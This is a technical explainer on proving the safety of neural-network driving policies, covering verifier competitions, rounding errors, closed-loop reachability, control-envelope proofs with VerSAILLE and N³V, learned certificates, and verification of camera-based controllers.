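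On one benchmark, for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN decided all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 violations. Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided 49. These results show that current tools can handle a network of this kind, but Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the property, so it is unclear from these results what was proved about the cruise control's behaviour.

### What size means

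The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input set | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a controlled quadrotor | 275 | Ring-shaped regions of flight states | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges for 5 flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every colour value in an image may change by 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
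| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Every colour value may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 36 of 45 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | The camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one changed pixel to changes throughout the image | 18 of 18 |

A network with more parameters needs more time and memory for each pass, which is tolerable if few passes are needed. On VGG16, the largest network, α,β-CROWN decided 15 of the 18 queries in under half a minute each. The other three took about 18 minutes each, and no other tool decided all three.

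The number of unstable neurons determines how much splitting may be necessary. The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates this effect by rewriting networks to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. The proof becomes harder even though the property being verified also stays the same.

Properties are harder to prove over a wider input set because more neurons are unstable and the relaxation is looser. The quadrotor network is about 500,000 times smaller than VGG16, but its queries cover whole regions of states instead of slight changes to one image. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these queries. The indoor networks are thousands of times larger than the quadrotor network, but the proofs about them cover only camera movements smaller than the width of a hair.

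The number of inputs also limits whether a tool can check a network by dividing up its input space. With five inputs, cutting each into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes, which a graphics processor can work through. A small image has 3,072 colour values, and cutting each range in half gives 2^3072 boxes, far too many to check, so for images the tools have to split on neurons instead.

The tools are still far from being able to verify current camera models. The benchmark's vision transformers were cut down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even so, the tools left many queries about them undecided. On the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most weights to +1 or −1, the tools found violations but did not prove any image robust.

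How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. To build another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit without a verdict on 2,994 of them (4.99%), which adds up to about 35 days of computing.

Widening the network raised the timeout rate from 6.6% to 14.3% for image changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the rate was 1.3% at either width. The networks in the second test had been trained for these larger changes, which probably made their proofs easier, but they classified only 57–58% of undisturbed images correctly, compared with 84–85% for the two networks trained for changes of up to 2/255.

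### Wrong answers

A sound verification method never calls an unsafe case safe, but the software that implements it can have bugs. The organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for incorrect answers in the main track: Agate 955 times, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox twice, and CORA and α,β-CROWN once each.

These totals mix two kinds of error. A tool may report a violation without a valid counterexample, which wastes an engineer's time, or it may claim to have proved a property that is false, which could put an unsafe policy on the road. Agate's developer attributes many of its failures to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, which is the first and less dangerous kind of error.

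False proofs are also harder to detect, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples the input set, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer says such verdicts are unsound, but the tool received credit for 204 of them and only two penalties of any kind. A good competition record is therefore weak evidence that a tool is sound.

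The same problem affects one of the most striking results. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images they could attack, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. Because ACT also gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the better-supported figure.

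Some benchmarks check whether the tools give correct answers. The answers for the 3-SAT networks are known, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed SoundnessBench, and the tool's only penalty came on that benchmark.

The query itself can be ambiguous. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) points out that the first version of the standard query format had no precise syntax or semantics and relied on a network format whose meaning is informal and keeps changing. Two tools could therefore read the same file and prove different claims. The new version defines what a query means, and it is the only version the cruise-control benchmark uses.

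### Rounding

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the car's computer rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double-precision arithmetic with results rounded down. Working from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and becomes 2⁵³. Subtracting first gives 1. Different chips and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders. A verifier that bounds the real-number network has therefore not bounded the program that runs in the car, and the paper argues that the real-number network is the wrong target for verification.

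Typical weights are far smaller than 2⁵³, so the differences are usually tiny. They matter when an output lies very close to its limit, which seems to have happened in the cruise-control benchmark. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN and each of the other two tools must have given opposite verdicts on at least one property.

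None of the three tools lost points. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, but its output may miss by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance earns full points but can't be used to penalise a tool that proved the property. The disputed counterexamples must therefore have relied on the tolerance.

If the output is an acceleration in m/s², an error of 0.0001 is harmless, and an engineer can allow for it by proving a slightly stricter limit. Such an error could matter more when the network chooses between manoeuvres by comparing scores, because a tiny change in one of two nearly equal scores can change the choice.

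PyRAT can account for rounding in its bounds, but its developers claim this only for calculations on an ordinary processor, not a graphics processor. A more direct approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems of this kind. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, but it solved at most 375 problems (41%) and raised 25 to 121 false alarms, depending on how it modelled the mathematical library. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in two of its three configurations but solved at most 162 problems. Only PeSCo called unsafe programs safe, in 10 to 27 cases.

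### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample. But if the verifier reports only that the property holds, an engineer has nothing to check, and the verifier may be a large program with bugs.

A proof-producing verifier also records the steps of its proof. For the second example above, the record contains the split at x = 0, the fact that both neurons are off in the left half, and the slope of ½ for the right half. A separate checker then confirms that the two halves cover the whole input set, that the slope lies between 0 and 1, and that the resulting bound of 0.5 is below 0.6. The checker can be a much simpler program because it doesn't have to search for the split or the slope, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

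Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition. Checking them would expose false proofs even when no other tool could find a counterexample. Unless a proof also covered rounding, it would apply only to the network computed with real numbers, not to the rounded one in the car.

### A parking agent

Bellotti, Berta and colleagues applied a verifier to a learned driving policy in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*. Their network parks a simulated Audi successfully in 96% of attempts. Five times a second, it receives current and recent values for 61 lidar distances and some vehicle signals, and sets the throttle, brake, steering and direction of travel.

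They chose three situations with a risk of collision and defined two dangerous outputs for each. Between two parked cars, for example, the network should not accelerate hard while steering sharply to either side. They used Marabou, a tool that translates the network and a query into constraints and searches for a solution. It found no solution to any of the six queries, so the network did not produce any of the dangerous outputs.

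Each situation was a single observation recorded during a successful parking manoeuvre, so the set X had only one member. Running the network once on each observation would have answered the same questions, apart from rounding. Bellotti and colleagues leave verifying ranges of inputs to future work.

The forbidden outputs also left a gap between throttle values of 0.5 and 0.75. With a vehicle behind the car, one query covered reversing with a throttle between 0.05 and 0.5, and the other covered 0.75 and above, so a network that reversed at 0.6 would have passed both.

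They then added random noise to the lidar readings, with 1,000 runs per test. In one test, 11% of the noisy readings made the network accelerate hard to the left between the parked cars, so a query whose input set included those readings would have failed. Under heavier noise the car often stayed where it was, although nobody had trained it to, and the system could ask the driver to take over when this happened. These runs test only sampled readings, so they don't prove how the network behaves on the readings in between.

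### From an output to a safe car

Even a proof over a wide input set only limits what the network outputs at one moment. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy always brakes at between 2 and 4 m/s² when an obstacle is less than 30 m ahead and the car is travelling at up to 15 m/s. From 15 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² stops the car in 28 m, but braking at 2 m/s² takes 56 m, so the policy could satisfy this property at every moment and still hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s.

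Requiring at least 4 m/s² would fix this case, but only because someone worked out the stopping distance separately. The query contains no model of the car, so it can't show how an acceleration would affect the car's motion. A proved bound also relies on correct sensor readings, as the proofs about planners do.

Each output also changes the next input. At five decisions a second, a 20-second parking manoeuvre takes 100 outputs, and the car's final position depends on all of them. A proof about the car's path has to cover the network and the car together over many time steps.

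## Proving that a neural network drives safely over time

There are two main ways to prove that a neural network drives a vehicle safely over time. A verifier can compute every state the vehicle might reach, one time step after another, up to some limit. Alternatively, it can show that the network never takes the vehicle out of a set of safe states, which proves safety for a drive of any length.

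### Following a set of states forward

Closed-loop reachability begins with the set of all states the car might start in. The verifier bounds the network's possible outputs for those states, then uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state. The next step starts from that set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the car is safe up to the last step.

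The computed sets tend to grow, even when the true error shrinks. Suppose a car's following gap is wrong by x metres, with x between −1 and 1, and the network always outputs a correction of −0.5x. The next error is x − 0.5x, so the true error halves at every step. A simple verifier adds the range of x, [−1, 1], to the range of the correction, [−0.5, 0.5], and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. Adding the ranges separately discards the fact that a large positive error always comes with a large negative correction.

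| Step | True error, at most | Computed error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 5 | 0.03 m | 7.6 m |
| 10 | 0.001 m | 57.7 m |

After ten steps, the computed set contains errors of more than 50 m, although the car has practically no error left. Almost any safety check would therefore fail.

If the verifier splits the starting range into 20 pieces of 0.1 m and treats each separately, the bound after one step falls from 1.5 m to 0.55 m. But splitting each of six state variables into 20 pieces would give 64 million boxes. Keeping the link between the correction and the error is often better. Linear relaxation does this by bounding the correction with linear functions of x, and with the best slopes it gives a bound of exactly 0.5 m here.

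The shape of the sets matters too. Many verifiers store each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If a square set 1 m wide turns by 45°, the smallest such box around it is 1.41 m wide. If that box turns by another 45°, the next one is 2 m wide. After a full turn in 45° steps, the box is 16 m wide, although the true set is still 1 m wide.

### CLIPPER and the ARCH-COMP problems

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier that uses both remedies. CLIPPER puts linear bounds around the equations of motion, much like those around a ReLU neuron, and joins them to the bounds on the network, so one calculation can cover several time steps.

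CLIPPER first quickly puts a box around the states at each step. If the check fails at some step, it traces the bounds from there back to the starting states without boxing anything in between. If the result is still too loose, it can split the states at an intermediate step as well as the starting states. On two test problems, with 96 pieces each way, allowing intermediate splits made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

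CLIPPER can also split neurons, but it never did so on the main test problems, because most of the looseness in the bounds came from the equations of motion. In a car model, only seven of the network's 500 neurons were unstable on the first pass.

The test problems come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem for adaptive cruise control. A car travelling at about 30 m/s is 79 to 100 m behind another, which is travelling at about 32 m/s and starts to brake at roughly 2 m/s². A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the rear car. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the rear car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

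CLIPPER proved this in 0.5 seconds, for six state variables and 50 time steps. Four other tools took 10 to 111 seconds, and a fifth gave no verdict. The proof covers only the first five seconds of driving. The car ahead is still travelling at about 23 m/s at that point, so the proof doesn't cover the rest of its slowing to a stop.

Akinwande and colleagues count 10 of 12 problems as solved, but only six of these are proofs of safety or of reaching a goal. In the other four, the specification is false, and "solved" means that CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. CLIPPER and every other tool in the comparison failed on a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a docking spacecraft with four.

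These results apply to a simplified version of the problems. In the original problems, the vehicles move continuously, while Akinwande and colleagues update each state once per control step, using the rates of change at the start of the step (forward Euler integration). Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) give results for the same problems in continuous time in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, and some of the verdicts differ.

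| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER, discrete steps | CORA, continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 3.2 s |
| Car driving to a target | 4 | Proved, 79 s | Proved, 8.0 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Inconclusive | Proved, 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Specification false | Proved, 4.1 s |

The times come from different computers, so only large differences are meaningful. CORA is an established reachability tool whose sets can tilt and curve, which probably explains its advantage on the turning car. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, also proved the quadrotor problem in continuous time, but it had to divide the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. No tool has solved the docking problem yet. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear specification, a speed limit that rises linearly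 with the distance to the other spacecraft. The specification is nonlinear because calculating speed and distance from the state variables involves squares and square roots.

Three of the four specifications that were false in discrete steps, including the pendulum's, are true in continuous time when the network acts at fixed intervals. The tool immrax models the network as reacting continuously, and the pendulum's specification then fails again. The network and the pendulum are the same in all three versions, so an engineer has to check that the proof uses the same timing as the vehicle.

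The networks are also small. None in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs.

### Removing the time limit

A longer horizon takes more computation and usually gives looser sets, so this method can't show that cruise control is safe for a whole journey. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) avoid this problem with a method called VerSAILLE. They start from a control envelope already proved safe in differential dynamic logic, the logic used earlier for planners. They then only need to show that the network's actions always stay inside the envelope.

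Their cruise-control example has a car ahead that holds a constant speed. Let p be the gap and w the closing speed, which is positive when the gap is shrinking. The network sets the car's acceleration a at least once every T seconds, and the hardest braking is B. The invariant is

p > 0 and w² ≤ 2Bp.

In words, full braking would still prevent a collision. The controller monitor is the condition that the network's choice must meet. Full braking always passes. Any other a within the car's limits passes if

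(w + aT)² < 2B(p − wT − ½aT²)

and the gap doesn't reach zero before the T seconds are over. The inequality requires that full braking would still be enough after the car has held a for T seconds. The claim to prove about the network N is then

for every p and w: invariant(p, w) → monitor(p, w, N(p, w)).

The example below uses B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s.

| Gap | Closing speed | Network's choice | Gap after 0.5 s | (w + aT)² | 2B × new gap | Allowed? |
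|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m/s | Hold speed | 15.0 m | 100 | 150 | Yes |
| 12 m | 10 m/s | Hold speed | 7.0 m | 100 | 70 | No |
| 12 m | 10 m/s | Brake at 3 m/s² | 7.4 m | 72 | 74 | Yes |

If the implication holds everywhere, safety follows by induction. The car starts in the invariant, and the network picks an action that the monitor allows. The proof about the envelope then guarantees that the car is still in the invariant when the network next acts. The verifier only has to examine one decision, so the query is the same kind as in the previous section, but the result holds for any length of time.

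The formulas contain squares and products, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built N³V, a tool that encloses each curve between straight segments and passes the resulting linear queries to an ordinary verifier. If that verifier reports a region of possible counterexamples, N³V checks the region against the exact formulas, which is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within such a region. With enough time, the method always finds either a proof or a real counterexample.

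N³V took 87 seconds to find that a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 neurons chose a forbidden action for about 3% of inputs. Simulation confirmed that some of these led to crashes. After two rounds of retraining, in which about 13% of the training runs started in the regions N³V had found, the network passed everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where an emergency-braking backup could take over. That proof took 124 seconds.

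For comparison, the best of four closed-loop reachability tools from 2022 took 711 seconds to show that the retrained system was safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states. General-purpose solvers ran for up to 12 hours without an answer.

The example is still far from a real car. It assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, and it sets B to 100, about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds. The formulas work for any B, but a network verified for one value must be verified again for another. The largest networks Teuber and colleagues verified, which advise pilots on avoiding collisions, had 270 neurons.

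### Learning the certificate as well

VerSAILLE needs a known invariant. For cruise control, an engineer can derive one from stopping distances, but for many vehicles and manoeuvres nobody has a suitable formula. In those cases, researchers train a second network to supply the invariant.

A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that separates the states the car can reach from the unsafe ones. In discrete time it must meet three conditions:

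- h(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- h(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If h(x) ≤ 0, then h(x′) ≤ 0, where x′ is the state after the policy's next action.

Because h starts at or below zero and can never rise above it, the car never reaches an unsafe state. In the cruise-control example, h = w² − 2Bp works. With a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, h is −20. Holding speed raises h to +30, which breaks the third condition, while braking at 3 m/s² raises it only to about −1.5. The conditions cover only the moments when the policy acts, so proving that a continuously moving car stays safe between those moments requires a further argument.

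A Lyapunov certificate shows that the car settles at its target. The certificate is a neural network V trained to be a Lyapunov function, as the optimal cost is in the stability proof for MPC. V normally meets the Lyapunov conditions only in some region, and the car could leave that region while V is still falling. The usual solution is to certify only the states where V is below a threshold, chosen so that all of these states lie inside the region. Since V can't rise there, a car that starts in a certified state stays in the certified set.

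Training and verification alternate:

1. Train the certificate network on sampled states, with a penalty for every violated condition. The policy can be trained at the same time.
2. Have a verifier search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If it proves that there are none, the certificate is valid.

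Nothing guarantees that the loop ends. But stopping after the first step, when the penalty has fallen to zero on millions of samples, would prove nothing about the states in between. Suppose the conditions fail in a small box that covers 1% of the range of each of four state variables. The box is a hundred-millionth of the space, so a million random samples have a 99% chance of missing it. The car may still enter the box, because its states aren't random and the policy could steer it there every time.

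Checking sample points can prove that the conditions hold everywhere if they hold at those points with a margin and there is a limit on how fast they can change. If the margin is 0.1 and no condition changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, checking a grid with points 0.02 apart covers all the points in between. For variables that each range over one unit, this takes about 6 million points in four dimensions and 16 billion in six.

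Teuber and colleagues showed that samples can miss problems in a policy as well as in a certificate. They trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it completed 30,000 test steps without a crash. They then checked it with N³V and found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. A crash required particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind in the tests hardly ever produced.

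The second step, verifying the certificate, is the bottleneck. When Teuber and colleagues reviewed this work in 2024, researchers had verified certificates for continuously moving systems only with very simple, linear controllers, and comparable proofs of safety over unlimited time had covered only networks of up to about 30 neurons. Teuber and colleagues suggest that N³V could also check learned certificates, since the conditions those certificates must meet are also nonlinear.

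### A network on a simulated highway

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a more realistic car in their highway study. Their proof for two cars in one lane, described earlier, lets the car ahead change its acceleration at any time. The network scores each of three actions (brake, keep speed or accelerate), and the car takes the highest-scoring one.

To connect the proof to these scores, the researchers worked out which actions the envelope allows in each state. Let the car travel at v and the car ahead at u. The car can rely on braking at b, while the car ahead may brake at up to B. The invariant requires the gap to exceed v²/(2b) − u²/(2B), the difference between their stopping distances. Braking is then always allowed. Keeping speed requires an extra vT metres, where T is the longest time between decisions. Accelerating at A requires an extra

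(1 + A/b)(vT + ½AT²),

which covers the distance travelled before the next decision and the longer stop from a higher speed. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, all three rates are 5 m/s² and T is one second, the car needs a gap of more than 20 m to keep its speed and more than 45 m to accelerate.

The study used highway-env, a widely used driving simulator. The simulator's default "brake" action can speed the car up, as described earlier, so the researchers trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly. N³V searched this network for 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions in which the network chose a forbidden action. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic, all of which braking could have prevented. They produced 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

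The researchers trace these failures to the training. Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond when one does. The simulator also seems to start its drives from a narrow range of situations, and it always gives the car full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes.

In a further test, 1,000 drives started from states inside the invariant, with the car ahead making an emergency stop and the network's car limited to its weakest guaranteed braking. The network crashed in 996 drives. When a monitor replaced every forbidden action with braking, there were no crashes, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. A version of the monitor that instead chose the network's highest-scoring allowed action did equally well.

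This second version normally intervenes only while the traffic behaves as the proof assumes. The simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched off the protection in most states. The researchers therefore checked only whether the car was inside the invariant, and they had to adjust even that check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

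They then trained a second network with the proof in mind. They started 80% of the training drives inside the invariant and gave the other cars a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. They also fixed the braking at 5 m/s² and cut the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time can grow exponentially with network size. This network did not crash in 1,000 drives behind a braking car.

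N³V still found 11,059 regions with forbidden actions, in 1.9 hours and with up to five cars on the road. Simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. These findings are compatible with the results of the 1,000 drives because the verifier searched every state in the invariant, however rarely it comes up. If the drives were random draws, we can be 95% confident only that crashes happen in fewer than about 0.3% of such drives.

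In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the car crashed even when the researchers made it brake fully, which the theorem rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator, like the discrete version of the ARCH-COMP problems, uses Euler steps, in which the car moves through each time step at the speed it had at the beginning. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² stops after 41 m instead of 40 m. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it stops after 40.1 m. Finer steps made these false crashes disappear, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

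Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current version of highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. They treated the written specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, although a proof can't show which of the two is closer to a real car, and they acknowledge that the reverse could be true in another project.

### What to do when a proof fails

A failed proof may mean that the policy is unsafe, or only that the method was too imprecise to show that it is safe.

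| What happened | What it means | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A reachable set touches an unsafe state | Inconclusive, because the car may be unable to reach that part of the set | Split the set, or keep the links between time steps |
| The network chooses an action outside the envelope | A definite breach of the envelope, but a crash only if the car gets into that state and the traffic is bad enough | Simulate from that state, then retrain or add a backup |
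| A learned certificate violates a condition | The certificate is invalid, but the policy may be safe | Retrain the certificate with the new counterexample |

In every case, a simulated crash is the quickest way to find out whether the danger is real. But the simulation needs checking too, as the false crashes on the highway show. When a run appears to break the specification, CORA computes a reachable set around it to rule out numerical error.

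If an engineer finds no crash and more computing doesn't help, they can prove a narrower claim. JuliaReach, another ARCH-COMP tool, couldn't verify the quadrotor for the full set of starting states, but it succeeded after the ranges of six variables were each narrowed by a factor of 100. The smaller set is a trillionth the size of the original, so the proof applies to few normal flights. For the docking spacecraft, halving the range of starting speeds was enough, so that proof is far more useful.

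Changing the network may help verification more than changing the claim to be proved. One ARCH-COMP problem has two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained on single states, as is usual, and the other on whole sets of nearby states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

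## Verifying policies that drive from camera images

Every proof so far has started from an explicit set of inputs, such as all gaps between 5 and 10 m. For a policy that drives from camera images, nobody knows how to write down the corresponding set. The image at a gap of 7 m also depends on the other car's colour, the sun, the road surface and the dirt on the lens, and no formula turns all of this into pixel values. Allowing every possible image doesn't help either, because most combinations of pixel values look like static, from which no policy could steer sensibly.

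Researchers therefore replace the camera with something simpler, and the proof covers only the replacement.

| Replacement | What can vary | What the proof covers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Every pixel separately, within a limit | Images very close to a recorded one | Weather, lighting and other views |
| A formula or blend | One or a few numbers, such as brightness | Every setting in the range, for the recorded images | Whether real weather changes images this way |
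| A reconstructed scene | The camera's position and angle | Every view within that range | Other scenes, and errors in the reconstruction |
| A generative network or world model | The car's state, and sometimes noise or lighting | Every image the network can produce | Whether the real camera's images are among them |
| A bounded perception error | The error in the estimated state | Any camera and network that keep within the bound | Whether they do |

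### Changing a recorded image

The simplest set is the one used earlier for image classifiers, in which every pixel of a recorded image may change by up to a fixed amount. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the road surface is at 0.4 and a lane line is at 0.8. If every pixel may change by 0.2, both can become 0.6 and the line disappears. But the set still excludes a night-time image, in which the line might darken to 0.2. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a set wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could take.

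A formula that changes the whole image at once avoids this. Multiplying every pixel by c and adding b covers a range of contrast and brightness with two unknown numbers, and the lane line stays brighter than the road. Weather is harder to model. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard fog formula, which fades each point towards grey according to its distance. The results resembled the fog in the CARLA simulator, but their networks reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so they abandoned the formula.

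*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take as the camera moves through a continuous range of viewpoints, such as 10 cm sideways. The scene is a Gaussian splat, a 3D reconstruction made of coloured, semi-transparent blobs. A small camera movement can change which blob is in front. If the tool simply allowed every order, several colours could all count as frontmost, and a pixel's upper bound could turn white. Li, Ji and colleagues therefore rewrote the blending step to bound each blob's contribution separately. The tool can handle scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

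### Networks that stand in for the camera

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can learn to generate a camera image from a car's state and a few random numbers. If the GAN replaces the camera, a verifier can pass a set of states through the GAN, the policy and the model of the car's motion to get the next set of states, as in the previous section.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), who also built CLIPPER, applied this approach to emergency braking in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. In their test, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The starting distances and speeds form a grid of 10,000 cells. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the cells undecided with a greyscale GAN simulating the camera. Akinwande and colleagues decided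 all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it on the cells the earlier verifier had left undecided.

That proof covers the images the GAN generates, which match the average brightness of the scene but lose most of its structure. On a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, they scored 0.449 against simulated camera frames. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model, a network that learns to generate what the sensors would observe. It scored 0.713 with a fourteenth as many parameters. It takes physical quantities such as the lighting as input instead of random noise, so an engineer can state which conditions a proof covers.

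With a colour version of this model, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found unsafe runs in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 were still unanalysed. These results are for a convolutional distance network with 98,000 parameters. The benchmark's original network has 1.73 million parameters and uses attention, the core operation in most large models, which verifiers still bound poorly. In about 10 hours of computing, they could prove only 10 cells safe with that network, compared with 120 for the convolutional one, although the attention network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

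*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the replacement further with a world model that produces exactly one image for each state. In another CARLA braking problem, this made the bounds on the safety margin almost four times narrower than with a GAN. But 56% of the starting set remained undecided after 800 seconds of computing, with runs of only two simulated seconds. The images and the network that processes them caused 78% of the looseness in the bounds on average, and the car's equations of motion caused the rest. A model with one image per state also cannot represent a change in the weather.

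The two teams disagree about how to train such a model. Geng and colleagues reward it for generating images that make the controller act as it would on the real ones, because errors in the background don't matter if they don't change the controller's actions. But they found that giving this goal too much weight makes the model fit the controller instead of the camera. Akinwande and colleagues train theirs on images alone and never adjust it to the controller. Neither team has a proof that connects its model to a real camera, only measurements of how well the generated images match real ones.

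### Perception as a bounded error

A verifier can also leave out the images and assume only that the estimated state is close to the true one. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 m to stop. It starts braking, without delay, when its estimate of the distance to an obstacle falls to 25 m. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 2 m, the true distance is at least 23 m when braking starts, and the car stops in time. If the estimate can be wrong by 3 m, the true distance may be only 22 m, so the proof fails.

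In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume a bound on the error and find the worst possible sequence of errors within it for an aircraft that taxis by camera and for a rover with a neural network controller. They note that a large enough bound can cover any error, but that a larger bound makes the analysis more cautious.

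The proof doesn't establish the bound itself, and a network verifier can't either, because the true distance isn't part of the image. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes perception contracts, which let the permitted error vary with the state. A contract could allow an error of 0.5 m at a distance of 10 m and 5 m at 80 m. Engineers choose a contract under which the vehicle is provably safe, and use labelled data to measure how often the perception network satisfies it. One team used such contracts to find the ranges of daylight and sun angle in which an automated landing system is safe.

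### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues verified networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. They trained four in CARLA, two for a highway and two for an arterial (a main urban road with tighter corners). For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. They trained each network to copy a larger teacher network, which they didn't verify. A conventional controller held the car at 20 mph (8.94 m/s), so the networks controlled only the steering.

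The set of images comes from pairs of frames, one clear and one degraded, that the simulator rendered from the same camera position. A number s between 0 and 1 blends them:

image(s) = clear + s · (degraded − clear).

A pixel with a value of 0.8 in clear conditions and 0.6 in fog has a value of 0.7 when s = 0.5. At each position, the verifier therefore has one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixel values. The researchers split the range of s into 16 intervals and used linear relaxation to bound the steering on each.

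They then needed a limit on the steering error. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle Δ (in radians), the car's heading after t seconds is wrong by vΔt/L, where v is the speed and L = 3.005 m is the distance between the axles. After T seconds the car has drifted sideways by

v²T²Δ/(2L).

With T = 1.85 s, the drift reaches 0.668 m when Δ is 0.0147 radians (0.84°). The researchers certified a network if fog, night or low sun could not change its steering by more than 0.84°, on average along the route, from its steering on the clear images.

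| Road | Trained on | ReLU neurons | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | 5,152 | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All four conditions | 15,456 | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | 50,944 | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
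| Arterial | All four conditions | 101,888 | Stayed in lane, **not certified** | Stayed in lane, **not certified** | Stayed in lane, certified |

On the highway, all six verdicts matched what the car did in simulation, partly because the researchers chose T = 1.85 s from the steering errors at which the car began to leave its lane on that road. The arterial, where they kept the same value, is the fairer test, and four of its six verdicts matched.

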